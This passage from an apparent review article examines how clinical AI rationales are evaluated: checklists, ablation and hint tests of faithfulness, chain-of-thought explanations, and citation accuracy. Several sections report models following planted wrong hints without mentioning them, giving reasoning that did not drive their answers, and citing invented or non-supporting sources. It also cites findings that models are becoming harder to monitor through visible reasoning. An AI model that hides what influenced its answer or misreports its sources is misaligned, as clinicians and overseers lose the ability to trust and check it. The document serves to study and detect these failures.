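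Judges agree more often when evaluators break a vague question, such as how good the reasoning is, into a checklist of yes-or-no items. Jiang and colleagues describe one such method, CheckEval, which raised average raw agreement among 12 judge models by 0.45. But even a reliable checklist may measure the wrong thing. On ExpertLongBench, a set of 11 long writing tasks from nine fields including medicine, models covered on average over two thirds of the items on experts' checklists, but coverage was only weakly correlated with accuracy. The best model's overall F1 score, which combines how much of its content was right with how much of the required content it supplied, was only 33.4 out of 100.

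A response can score well for coverage without being correct, because it can address a checklist item and get it wrong. If one item is the likely cause of a fever, a model that confidently names the wrong infection has still covered it. Ruan and colleagues, who built ExpertLongBench, concluded that high coverage can make an incorrect response look like an expert's. MedThink-Bench is stricter because it requires a rationale to support each expert step, but its reasoning scores still correlated only moderately with accuracy.

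A checklist can also give trivial and vital items the same weight. Equal weighting would have overstated the performance of the models in the study by Ismail and colleagues, which met most of the simple criteria but well under half of those critical to safety. For over half of the critical criteria, every model failed. The omissions included advice to seek emergency care and warnings about treatments that could harm the patient. Suppose a checklist has 80 simple items, of which a model meets 85%, and 20 critical ones, of which it meets 37%. Its total score is about 75%, which could suggest competence. Jiang and colleagues propose capping the total whenever a critical item is missing, so that good marks elsewhere can't compensate.

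Ismail and colleagues could count these omissions because clinicians had listed in advance what each response needed to include. Raters without such a list have to work out what a rationale should contain, which can take as long as assessing the patient from scratch.

This may be why the *ClinicRealm* clinicians flagged so few omissions. They had the same records as the model but reported missing information in only two of the 60 false alarms and in none of the other cases. Models may have fewer chances to leave out something vital in prediction tasks than in Ismail's scenarios. But the clinicians may also have missed omissions that a prepared list would have revealed.

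In one of DeepSeek R1's seven errors, the rationale was incomplete but seemed sound. A patient's leg had suddenly lost its blood supply. The model identified the case as an emergency and atrial fibrillation as a likely source of the clot, compared surgery with clot-dissolving drugs and recommended surgery to remove the clot. The exam's answer was to start heparin, an anticoagulant, because that should be done first. Surgery might well have been the right treatment an hour later, and a rater who checked each statement would have found little to object to.

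### Overconfidence

A rationale can also mention every important finding but give some of them too much weight. The Script Concordance Test, which medical educators use to assess judgement under uncertainty, is designed to detect this. For example, a test-taker might read about a breathless patient who may have a clot in the lung, learn that one calf is swollen, and rate how this changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts answers the same question, and the score depends on how well the test-taker's answer matches theirs.

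Jiang and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten models. The models, including those trained to reason at length, scored substantially lower than they do on multiple-choice exams. They chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, treating weak evidence as strong and irrelevant findings as informative.

Models can also exaggerate certainty when they summarise a record. In a 2026 study by Du and colleagues, also described by Jiang and colleagues, models preserved the original level of diagnostic uncertainty less than half the time. They made some definite findings sound vague and turned some "possible" findings into definite ones. If a scan report mentions possible pneumonia and the rationale says the patient has pneumonia, every later step may still follow logically. A rater who sees only the rationale can't detect the change, and one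 who has the record must find the original sentence and notice that the rationale left out the word "possible".

Overconfidence makes a rationale less useful even when its conclusion is right, because readers can't tell which cases to check more carefully if a model sounds equally sure about all of them. In *ClinicRealm*, raters flagged misplaced confidence in eight of the 60 false alarms and two of the 39 right predictions. These flags may be a useful warning sign, but they would have missed most of the errors.

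### When closer agreement comes with worse answers

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model to give the reasons experts give also makes its answers more accurate. The study looked at medical coding, in which hospitals turn the text of a discharge summary into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. A coding program's rationale is the set of words it highlights as evidence for each code. To measure how closely these rationales matched those of experts, the researchers had people mark the supporting passages in 150 discharge summaries.

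PLM-ICD, a program that assigns medical codes, performed well without highlighting the same evidence as human experts. On the 50 most common codes, it achieved an F1 score of about 73 out of 100. (F1 balances the share of assigned codes that were right against the share of correct codes that the program found.) But its highlighted passages almost never matched the ones experts had marked, with an F1 score below 1 for exact matches. Google's Gemini 2 Flash came closest to the experts' passages, at 21.6, but it had been given the codes and only asked to find passages that supported them.

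The researchers then used Gemini's passages to train medical coding programs in two ways. In one, they rewarded PLM-ICD for highlighting those passages as well as for choosing the right codes. The overlap between its highlights and the words people had marked rose slightly, from 9.5 to 10.6, and its coding score barely fell, from 73.4 to 73.3.

The other was to train a different kind of program to find the supporting passages and label each with its code, so the codes came directly from the evidence. Exact matches with human passages rose to 26.5, compared with 4.1 for PLM-ICD on the same task and 18.2 for Gemini. The coding score hardly changed when all codes were pooled (67.8, against 68.2 for PLM-ICD). But when every code counted equally, however rare, the score fell from 61.1 to 53.5, so the program must have done worse on the less common codes. The program also found more of the correct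 codes but assigned more wrong ones.

This doesn't prove that agreement with experts caused the loss, because the two programs work differently and the researchers trained the new one on only 5,000 documents. One possible explanation is that people mark the few phrases that justify a code, while a program can also use many weak clues spread across the document, such as a drug or test that doctors often order for a certain disease. PLM-ICD's results fit this explanation because it lost less accuracy than another leading program when the researchers deleted the words it had highlighted. A program that must justify each code with a passage a person would choose can make little use of such clues, even when they would help it choose the right code.

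## Whether the stated reasons drive the model's answer

Expert raters can judge whether a rationale is a good argument, but not whether the model's answer depended on it. Outsiders can't examine the internal workings of the leading commercial models, so researchers test this by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes.

Researchers mostly use two tests to check whether a model's stated reasons drive its answer. In an ablation test, they remove a finding that the model gave as a reason. If the answer stays the same, the finding may not have mattered. In a hint test, they add something medically irrelevant, such as a note that names one of the options as correct. If the model switches to that option and its rationale does not mention the note, the rationale has left out a cause of the answer.

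### Removing one reason at a time

Bolla and colleagues turned ablation into a score. A model answers an exam question and lists the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five. The researchers delete one concept at a time from the question and ask again:

*score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer ÷ all cited concepts*

Their worked example concerns a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed great vessel of the heart. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked what further tests would probably find, GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone. Its reason was DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can affect the heart, the face and the parathyroid glands. Removing the five concepts it cited had these effects:

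- the unusual facial features: no change
- the heart defect: the answer changed to a "double bubble" on a scan, a sign of a blocked bowel
- the mother's substance use: no change
- DiGeorge syndrome: the answer changed
- hypoparathyroidism, or too little parathyroid hormone: the answer changed

Three of the five concepts mattered, so the score is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Bolla and colleagues describe the other two concepts as rationalisations that the model added after the fact.

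It is hard to see what the researchers removed in this example, because DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism are the model's conclusions and neither appears among the patient's findings in the printed case. The researchers also had the case reworded in three ways, with instructions to keep every clinical detail, and GPT-4o-mini changed its answer for one of them. Some of the changes that followed a deletion may therefore have had little to do with what was deleted.

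Bolla and colleagues tested six models on 150 questions from American licensing exams and found that only 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The average score was 0.212 for right answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. They call this the correctness paradox, and suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language.

Part of the difference may simply come from random variation in the models' answers. If a model is about equally likely to choose either of two options, its answer will often change when it is asked again, whatever the researchers have removed, and the concepts it cited will seem to matter even if they don't. Bolla and colleagues measured this variation by asking each unchanged question ten times, but they do not report correcting the scores for it. The last column of the table is derived from their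 consistency figures.

| Model | Questions right | Cited concepts that changed the answer | Different answers when nothing was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82% | 33% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 23% | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 28% | 27% |

If the models' answers varied as much during the ablation test, chance could explain nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score but only a small part of MedGemma's. Even MedGemma gave its usual answer less than 70% of the time on some questions. On those, 90% of the concepts it cited counted as causal, as one would expect if it were close to guessing.

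Bolla and colleagues also found that models scored lower on questions they answered more consistently (rank correlation −0.466), and warn against treating consistent answers as a sign of sound reasoning. The warning may be right, but random changes of answer would produce the same correlation by lowering consistency and raising the score.

In the same study, pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. (Two lists of five concepts with one in common share one of nine, or 11%.) This low overlap may not mean that the models reached the same answers for different reasons, because a single model that answered the same question repeatedly shared only about 3% to 14% of its concepts from one attempt to the next. Some of the mismatch could come from wording, such as "cardiac anomalies" on one list and "overriding great vessel" on another. Agreement between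 two models is still weak corroboration if they learned the same shortcut, but we can't tell from these lists whether they did.

### Removing facts from the question

Afolabi and colleagues, in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran an ablation test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 100 licensing-exam questions, the model gave up to five reasoning steps and copied out the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out the words for each step and asked the question again. This changed ChatGPT's answer for only 10% of the steps, Gemini's for 11% and Claude's for 12%.

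In this test, the researchers redacted text in the question, and the model then reasoned afresh about the edited question. Jiang and colleagues call the test the closest existing solution for testing faithfulness in clinical reasoning, but they inaccurately describe it as redacting reasoning steps. It shows whether the answer needed a certain fact about the patient, not whether writing a reasoning step helped to produce the answer.

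To find out whether a model's stated reasons drive its answer, researchers have to edit the reasoning and see what the model concludes from the edited version. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment of this kind, in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes and reworded it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

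Removing steps lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 92% to 90%, Gemini's from 89% to 84% and Claude's from 86% to 78%. (The paper's text gives a fall of only one point for Claude, but the larger fall in its tables fits the other results.) Afolabi and colleagues also argue that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, which would suggest that the answers did not depend on the steps. When ChatGPT was right at first, 5% of removals made it wrong, and when it was wrong at first, 31% made it right. But it was right at first on 92 questions and wrong on only eight, so the removals did more harm than good overall. Some wrong answers may also have been corrected by chance, since even a random new choice can be right.

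### When several findings point to the same diagnosis

One question in this study illustrates a more basic problem with removing reasons one at a time. A six-month-old boy has had repeated bacterial infections. He has light skin and silver hair, and some of his white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside. The diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder, and the model quoted all three findings to support it.

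When the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the model lost almost no information, because the next sentence still said that the boy had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. Blanking out the silver hair would leave the blood cells, which still suggest the syndrome, and blanking out the blood cells would leave the hair, which fits none of the other four options. A doctor who had used all three findings could therefore give the same answer after every deletion, and so score 0 out of 3.

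Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that each of several causes would have been enough on its own. It could explain why scores are low when questions are easy and when answers are right. An easy question often describes a typical patient with several clues to the same diagnosis, while a hard one may depend on a single detail. Bolla and colleagues sorted their questions by how well the six models did on them. MiniMax scored 0.035 on the easy questions and 0.382 on the hard ones, although only 23 questions counted as hard. Overdetermination may also help explain why symptoms mattered less often than anatomical findings (19.2% against 31.8%), since patients tend to have several symptoms of the same illness.

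None of this shows that the models used the reasons they gave. A model that recognised the question from its training data would also keep its answer after each deletion. Afolabi and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found signs of such pattern matching. Bedi and colleagues replaced the right option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers", and every model's accuracy fell substantially. We would expect a low ablation score both from a model that relied on a shortcut and from one that weighed several good reasons.

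Removing several findings at once would help tell these apart. If the model still diagnosed Chediak-Higashi syndrome after all the boy's cited findings were removed, something it had not cited must have been enough. Five cited findings can be removed in 31 combinations, so a full test would take more runs, but researchers could start by comparing what happens when they remove all the cited findings with what happens when they remove a similar amount of uncited text. Both research teams leave removing several reasons at once to future work. VERDICT, the trial-matching system, already searches for such combinations.

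Deletion can also mislead in the other direction, since an answer may change simply because the edited case is unlike the text that models usually read. Barez and colleagues make this point about edited reasoning, but it applies to edited questions too. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that redaction doesn't have much of this effect, but they accept that they can't rule it out.

### Planting a hint

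Hint tests mostly avoid the problem of overdetermination. If a model changes from a right answer to the wrong one named in a hint, the hint almost certainly made the difference. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to the same 100 questions stating that a particular option was correct. When the line named the right option, the models were right 99% to 100% of the time. When it named a wrong one, they usually followed it:

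| Model | Right with no hint | Right with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Mentioned using the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the wrong hint about as often when it mentioned the hint (80.4%) as when it did not (79.6%). Mentioning the hint would still help a doctor, who could see that the answer came from it and know to disregard that answer. In 39 of the 100 cases, though, Claude gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint.

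These tests exaggerate how easily a model would be misled in a clinic. A line that states the correct answer resembles an instruction from the examiner, and the models are trained to follow instructions. But milder hints are common in practice, such as a GP's question that already names apixaban. Afolabi and colleagues tested only explicit hints, so their figures don't measure how often milder ones sway a model.

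They also tested whether the position of the right answer influenced the models. Before each question, the model saw three solved examples in which the right answer was always option B. A model that followed this pattern should have chosen B even when B was wrong, but the models did so only 1% or 2% of the time. No rationale mentioned position, but this is not a sign of unfaithfulness because position had so little influence on the answers. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a similar pattern often led GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to choose the favoured option, and their explanations never mentioned it. Newer models may resist this bias better, or the medical questions may have been too easy for it to matter.

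The figures for how often rationales mentioned using a hint are probably too low. A program searched each rationale for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it would have missed subtler mentions. It also searched only the two to four sentences of reasoning that the model gave with its answer. Many current models first write a longer chain of thought, which the user may never see.

Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 general-knowledge and science questions with six types of hint. In cases where a hint had changed the answer, Young searched for keywords acknowledging the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A developer with access to the full chain could therefore spot many influences that a clinician reading only the answer would miss.

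Models also differ widely in how often they acknowledge the hint. In Young's main results, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Training methods and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The average was 53.9% for hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user, the type most like a GP naming a drug.

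These rates depend partly on how researchers define an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same responses using three methods, the results spanned 12.9 percentage points. The rates also depend on whether the hint is good. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In the medical test, Claude similarly mentioned about half of the wrong hints and none of the right ones. A doctor who supplied a correct diagnosis would therefore be especially unlikely to learn that the model had used it.

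### How the models' answers looked to readers

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the three models' replies to 30 questions from r/AskDocs, an online medical forum. The raters did not know which model wrote each reply. Physicians scored the replies from 1 to 5 for logic, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. Lay people scored them for trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they gave clear steps to take.

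The physicians gave ChatGPT the highest average score for accuracy (4.03, against 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini) and the lowest for potential harm. But the three models scored almost the same for logical consistency (4.10, 4.06 and 4.02), so a hospital that compared them only on coherence would not have seen how much they differed in accuracy.

Lay people trusted ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about equally, with average ratings from 3.83 to 3.98. Their trust in ChatGPT's replies rose with the physicians' scores for logic (correlation 0.50) but not with those for accuracy (0.03). Trust in Gemini's replies rose with both scores (0.45 and 0.47), and trust in Claude's rose with neither. Each correlation is based on only 30 replies, and agreement among the raters was moderate.

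The ratings can't show whether people find unfaithful rationales convincing, because nobody rated the rationales from the ablation and hint tests. The forum replies were short pieces of advice, and the researchers did not test whether the reasons in them had influenced the models.

### Can a chain of thought explain an answer?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought does not explain a model's answer unless other evidence confirms it. One reason they give is that a model carries out many calculations in parallel, while a written explanation describes one step after another, so the text can at best describe some of them. They cite research by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One process inside the model looked up the approximate sum of two numbers of that size, while others did the arithmetic. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described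 the school method of carrying the one.

Deleting a written step often doesn't change a model's answer, because the model has several routes to it. Barez and colleagues treat this as a sign of unfaithfulness, since they count a step as irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer the same. That standard seems too strict for medicine. Doctors look for findings that corroborate one another, and the boy's silver hair is a real reason to diagnose Chediak-Higashi syndrome even if his blood cells would have been enough. A more suitable standard would be whether the model used a finding rather than whether it needed the finding, but that is much harder to test from outside the model.

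In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) defend chains of thought against the hint tests. They argue that an explanation that leaves out the hint is incomplete, but that what it includes may still be true. They tested three small models on general reasoning questions with hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time, much as in earlier studies.

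One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. The chain of thought had therefore influenced those answers even though it did not mention the hint.

In another, they separated the influence of the hint itself from the influence of the reasoning that the model wrote after reading it. They gave the model the original question, without the hint, but with the reasoning it had written when the hint was there:

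*effect through the reasoning = probability of the hinted answer with the hint-influenced reasoning − probability with the original reasoning*

Suppose the model can no longer see the hint, and it gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% with its original reasoning and 40% with the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint. The new reasoning alone has added 30 percentage points, even though it never mentions the hint. With the professor's opinion as the hint, this effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the hint changed the answers partly by changing the reasoning.

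They also argue that models would mention hints more often if they had more chances to. With 16 attempts at each question, the probability that at least one of Gemma 3 4B's explanations mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But a clinician usually reads only one explanation, and a low rate of mentions per explanation could produce that figure. If each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 89% of the time. For hints hidden in the formatting of the question, extra attempts hardly helped the small models.

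Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of the tests on two larger models with broadly similar results, but they did not use medical questions. The language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The three-dots test results still held when Zaman and Srivastava kept only chains that contained no words from the hint.

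Their reply shows that a rationale can leave out a hint without the rest of it being false. How much this helps a clinician depends on what they want to know. If the written steps helped produce the model's advice, a GP who finds a false step has found a fault in the process behind the advice, and has good reason to correct the mistake and ask again. But if the model argued for apixaban because the GP's question mentioned it, the GP still doesn't know that the argument began with their own suggestion. The rationale will look like independent support, whether it is called unfaithful or merely incomplete. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but think that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous.

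Asking a model to write out its reasoning affects its answers to clinical questions, often for the worse. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text, such as health records and case reports. On average, 86.3% of the models scored lower when asked to reason step by step than when asked only for an answer. The loss tended to be smaller for stronger models and for reasoning that covered more of the medical concepts in the clinical text.

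This is evidence that writing out the reasoning affects the answer, but not that the stated reasons drive it. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when trained to produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Some of the effect of a chain of thought may likewise come from the extra computation, regardless of what the words mean.

The case for trusting a chain of thought is strongest when a model can't solve the problem without one. If it has to write down intermediate results and work from them, as a person does in long division, the text is part of the process that produces the answer. Barez and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest judging faithfulness task by task. But the range of such problems is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models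 increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Routine clinical questions are probably among the first that models can answer without writing out their reasoning. A current model could very likely recommend apixaban for the GP's patient without writing any steps. Its four-step rationale might still describe what it took into account, but the GP couldn't infer this from the steps coming before the answer.

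## Whether citations help clinicians catch errors

A clinician who can't tell what drove a model's answer can still check its claims against the sources it cites. Checking exposes an error only if the source gives the clinician a reason to doubt the answer. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, separate three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. In the apixaban case, the guideline is real and supports the claim but is not adequate for a patient who has just had a bleed.

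### Invented sources

Invented references are the easiest of these failures to detect, because a clinician can look them up. They also seem to be rare in specialised tools that search the literature before answering. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in reply to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated (*Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*).

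General-purpose chatbots do worse at citing sources. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that only 49% of the model's references matched the PubMed database in every detail, though some of the mismatches were minor typos. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared answers about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. All 47 of OpenEvidence's references were verifiable, while DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none, but 34 of its 40 citations mentioned guidelines too vaguely to look up.

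### Real sources that don't support the claim

A working link is weak evidence that the source supports the claim. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o and GPT-5 to cite articles by PubMed number. Every number led to a real article, but most numbers of the right length would. The cited articles gave no support to 96% of GPT-4o's claims and 86% of GPT-5's. For one claim about skin moisturisers, GPT-5 cited an article on imaging for keyhole surgery.

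When the models wrote ordinary references, fewer led to a real article, but those that did were more relevant. Even so, 43% to 56% of the claims had no support in the article, depending on the model and citation style. This probably overstates the problem, because the small language model that checked for support read only titles and abstracts and would have missed evidence in the body of an article. The same small model found support for only 54% of about 57,000 cited statements in published clinical guidelines.

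Some of the guidelines' citations were wrong. The program marked about 5% of the statements as contradicting their source, and reviewers checked 100 of these and confirmed 32. One guideline stated that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks afterwards, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit.

Models that search the web before answering have also cited sources that don't support their claims. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and that nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

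Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, set 14 newer models a stricter task. The models received 222 synthetic clinical questions and relevant sections of American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim, so that a reader could check it without opening another document. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and an LLM judge decided whether the quotations alone supported every point of the claim. The judge's verdicts agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 (kappa 0.86 and 0.81).

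Eleven of the 14 models attached genuine quotations to at least 90% of their claims. But the share of claims with full support ranged from 13% for GPT-4.1 mini to 78% for GPT-5 mini. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98% of its claims but fully supported only 37%. Telling the models to support every point of a claim improved most of their results, but fully supported claims were still less common than claims with genuine quotations.

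Most of the unsupported material was extra detail. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation supported the drug and the dose, but not the starting week. The judge found only two claims in the study that a quotation contradicted.

For 316 of the 414 Claude Opus 5 claims without full support, a further search found the missing evidence in the guideline sections the model had read. A clinician who treated all 414 claims as suspect would therefore be wrong about roughly three quarters of them, and would have to read more of the guideline to find out which.

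A source can fully support a claim that is wrong for the patient. Zhang and colleagues warn that the claim may not even be correct, since a guideline can be out of date. Patient records contain errors too. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes tests of 20 language models in which mistakes in realistic discharge notes misled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations did. If a discharge letter wrongly lists an allergy to penicillin, a rationale can quote the letter exactly and still lead to the wrong antibiotic.

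### How physicians used citations in the CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested what physicians do with cited evidence. Their system, CORA, answers questions about skin disease. It searches guidelines and a textbook, searches again if it judges the results insufficient, then answers and shows the passages it used. The study's version ran on Llama 4 Scout, a model that a hospital can install on its own computers.

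The participants were 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions in all. For every question, the physician:

1. chose an answer without help
2. saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and marked each passage as supporting that answer or not
3. kept the original answer or changed it

The researchers told raters to judge support separately from whether CORA's answer seemed correct. They also highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the sources' names so that a well-known textbook would not get higher ratings for its reputation.

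The 46 physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Accuracy improved for 37 of them, stayed the same for eight and fell for one. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Another 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong.

The study can't show how much of this gain came from the citations, because nobody saw CORA's answers without them or reconsidered a question without CORA. The physicians also did worse than CORA alone, which the published figures imply was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). If they had copied every answer, they would have scored about five points higher but accepted all 92 of CORA's wrong answers, including 31 where they had in fact kept the right answer against its advice.

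Chanda and colleagues therefore report two rates, each limited to cases in which following the advice would change whether the physician was right:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** among cases where the physician was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the physician switched to the AI's answer. This happened in 110 of 171 cases, or 64.3%.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** among cases where the physician was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the physician kept the right answer. This happened in 31 of 48 cases, or 64.6%.

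Physicians who copied everything would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and those who ignored CORA would have the reverse. The actual rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

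Physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer in its citations resisted nearly all the bad advice, but they also rejected two thirds of the good advice. When physicians did see support and the advice disagreed with their own answer, they switched 77% of the time if the advice was right, and gave up a right answer 65% of the time (15 of 23 cases) if it was wrong. Once they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they showed little further ability to tell good advice from bad.

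These numbers don't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind, because the researchers did not assign support at random and physicians rated that support after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to mark a passage as supportive. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations increased people's trust in an AI's answers even when chosen at random. However, the participants were not experts, and the experiment measured stated trust rather than decisions. Trials that randomise explanations give better evidence of cause and effect.

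The figures for wrong advice are also imprecise, because they rest on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the RSR of 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. And the researchers used only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of those they had compiled. Citations might be less useful on the other questions.

Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers, so any apparent support must have been an illusion. They assume that the source is correct and applies to the patient. A GP who marked the European guideline as supporting apixaban would have read it correctly, even though the advice was wrong.

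### Missing support as a test for errors

Doctors judge a diagnostic test by how many ill people it detects and how many healthy people it wrongly flags. Citations can be judged the same way if an error by CORA is treated as the illness and the lack of a supporting citation as the positive result.

Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions, and the majority decided whether at least one citation supported CORA's answer. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Chanda and colleagues report, and they match the study's odds ratio of 6.76.

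| | CORA wrong | CORA right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supporting citation | 13 | 25 | 38 |
| At least one supporting citation | 11 | 143 | 154 |
| Total | 24 | 168 | 192 |

Missing support flagged 13 of the 24 errors (a sensitivity of 54%) and 25 of the 168 correct answers (15%). Because correct answers were much more common than errors, they made up about two thirds of the flagged answers.

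The ratings helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones. An answer had a 12.5% chance of being wrong overall, 34% if no citation supported it, and 7% if at least one did. A 7% risk may be acceptable for a mild rash, but not for deciding whether to remove a possible melanoma. The other 11 errors, 46% of the total, looked supported, and the reliance figures suggest that physicians are least likely to resist these errors. Because the sample contained so few errors, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

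A clinician at work usually has only one opinion about a citation, not a majority of three. Counts of individual ratings, derived from the study's percentages, show that physicians saw no support in 46 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong and in 122 of the 644 where it was right. One physician's rating therefore flagged 50% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19% of the right answers, both slightly worse than the majority's rates.

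### EviGen's automatic flags

A program could do some of this checking before a clinician reads the rationale. Li, Burre and colleagues (2026), in *EVIGEN*, describe a system that makes predictions from long patient records, such as whether a child will receive a diagnosis of ADHD or a hospital patient will die within a year. EviGen works in three stages:

1. A trained search program selects the passages and diagnosis codes that best predict the outcome. It estimates the patient's risk and scores how much each item raised or lowered that estimate.
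2. A language model writes a rationale from the selected items. For each one it must give an exact quotation, a link to the original note and a short explanation of why the item matters. A separate program flags any quotation that isn't in the note.
3. Another language model, the verifier, estimates the probability that each step of the rationale is correct. It flags steps that score below 50% and labels the likely type of error, such as an invented fact or a citation to the wrong note.

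EviGen's design makes its rationales easier to check, but clinicians still need to check them. Li and colleagues tested whether every quotation was genuine and whether the reasoning followed from the quotations. Between 27% and 68% of EviGen's rationales passed both tests, depending on the language model and the type of prediction. In 11 of 12 comparisons, more rationales passed with EviGen than when a language model was given either the whole record or passages selected by an ordinary search.

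To train the verifier, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini plant errors in good rationales, for instance by changing a number or exaggerating how much a finding had contributed to the prediction. Given one correct step and one corrupted one, the trained verifier rated the correct step higher about 98% of the time.

The verifier was much less successful with rationales that nobody had tampered with. Llama 3.1 70B wrote ten rationales for each of 300 patients, the verifier ranked them, and an LLM judge tested whether the reasoning followed from the quotations. The rationales ranked last passed 42% of the time, compared with an average of 54% for the other nine. But those ranked first passed 57% of the time and those ranked eighth 53%, so the verifier barely distinguished among most of them. Language models' own mistakes are probably subtler than a changed number.

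Nobody has tested whether the flags help clinicians catch errors, and Li and colleagues call the verifier a preliminary screening tool. In a small pilot, six of seven medical students preferred EviGen's rationales to two alternatives. The students could not see the patients' records, so they had to assume the predictions were right and the quotations were real.

The verifier would also have difficulty detecting what the search stage had missed. The children's records averaged more than 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments), but the verifier trained on texts of at most 2,048 tokens, including the rationale. If the search stage had passed over the GP's discharge letter, the verifier could not have taken it into account.

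The search stage may be more useful than the verifier for a patient like this one, because it chooses passages by how well they predict an outcome rather than how closely they resemble a question. A search for text about atrial fibrillation and anticoagulants could easily miss a letter about a haematoma. Training the search to predict serious bleeding should make it more likely to find the letter, but Li and colleagues have not built a system for that purpose.

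### The time that checking takes

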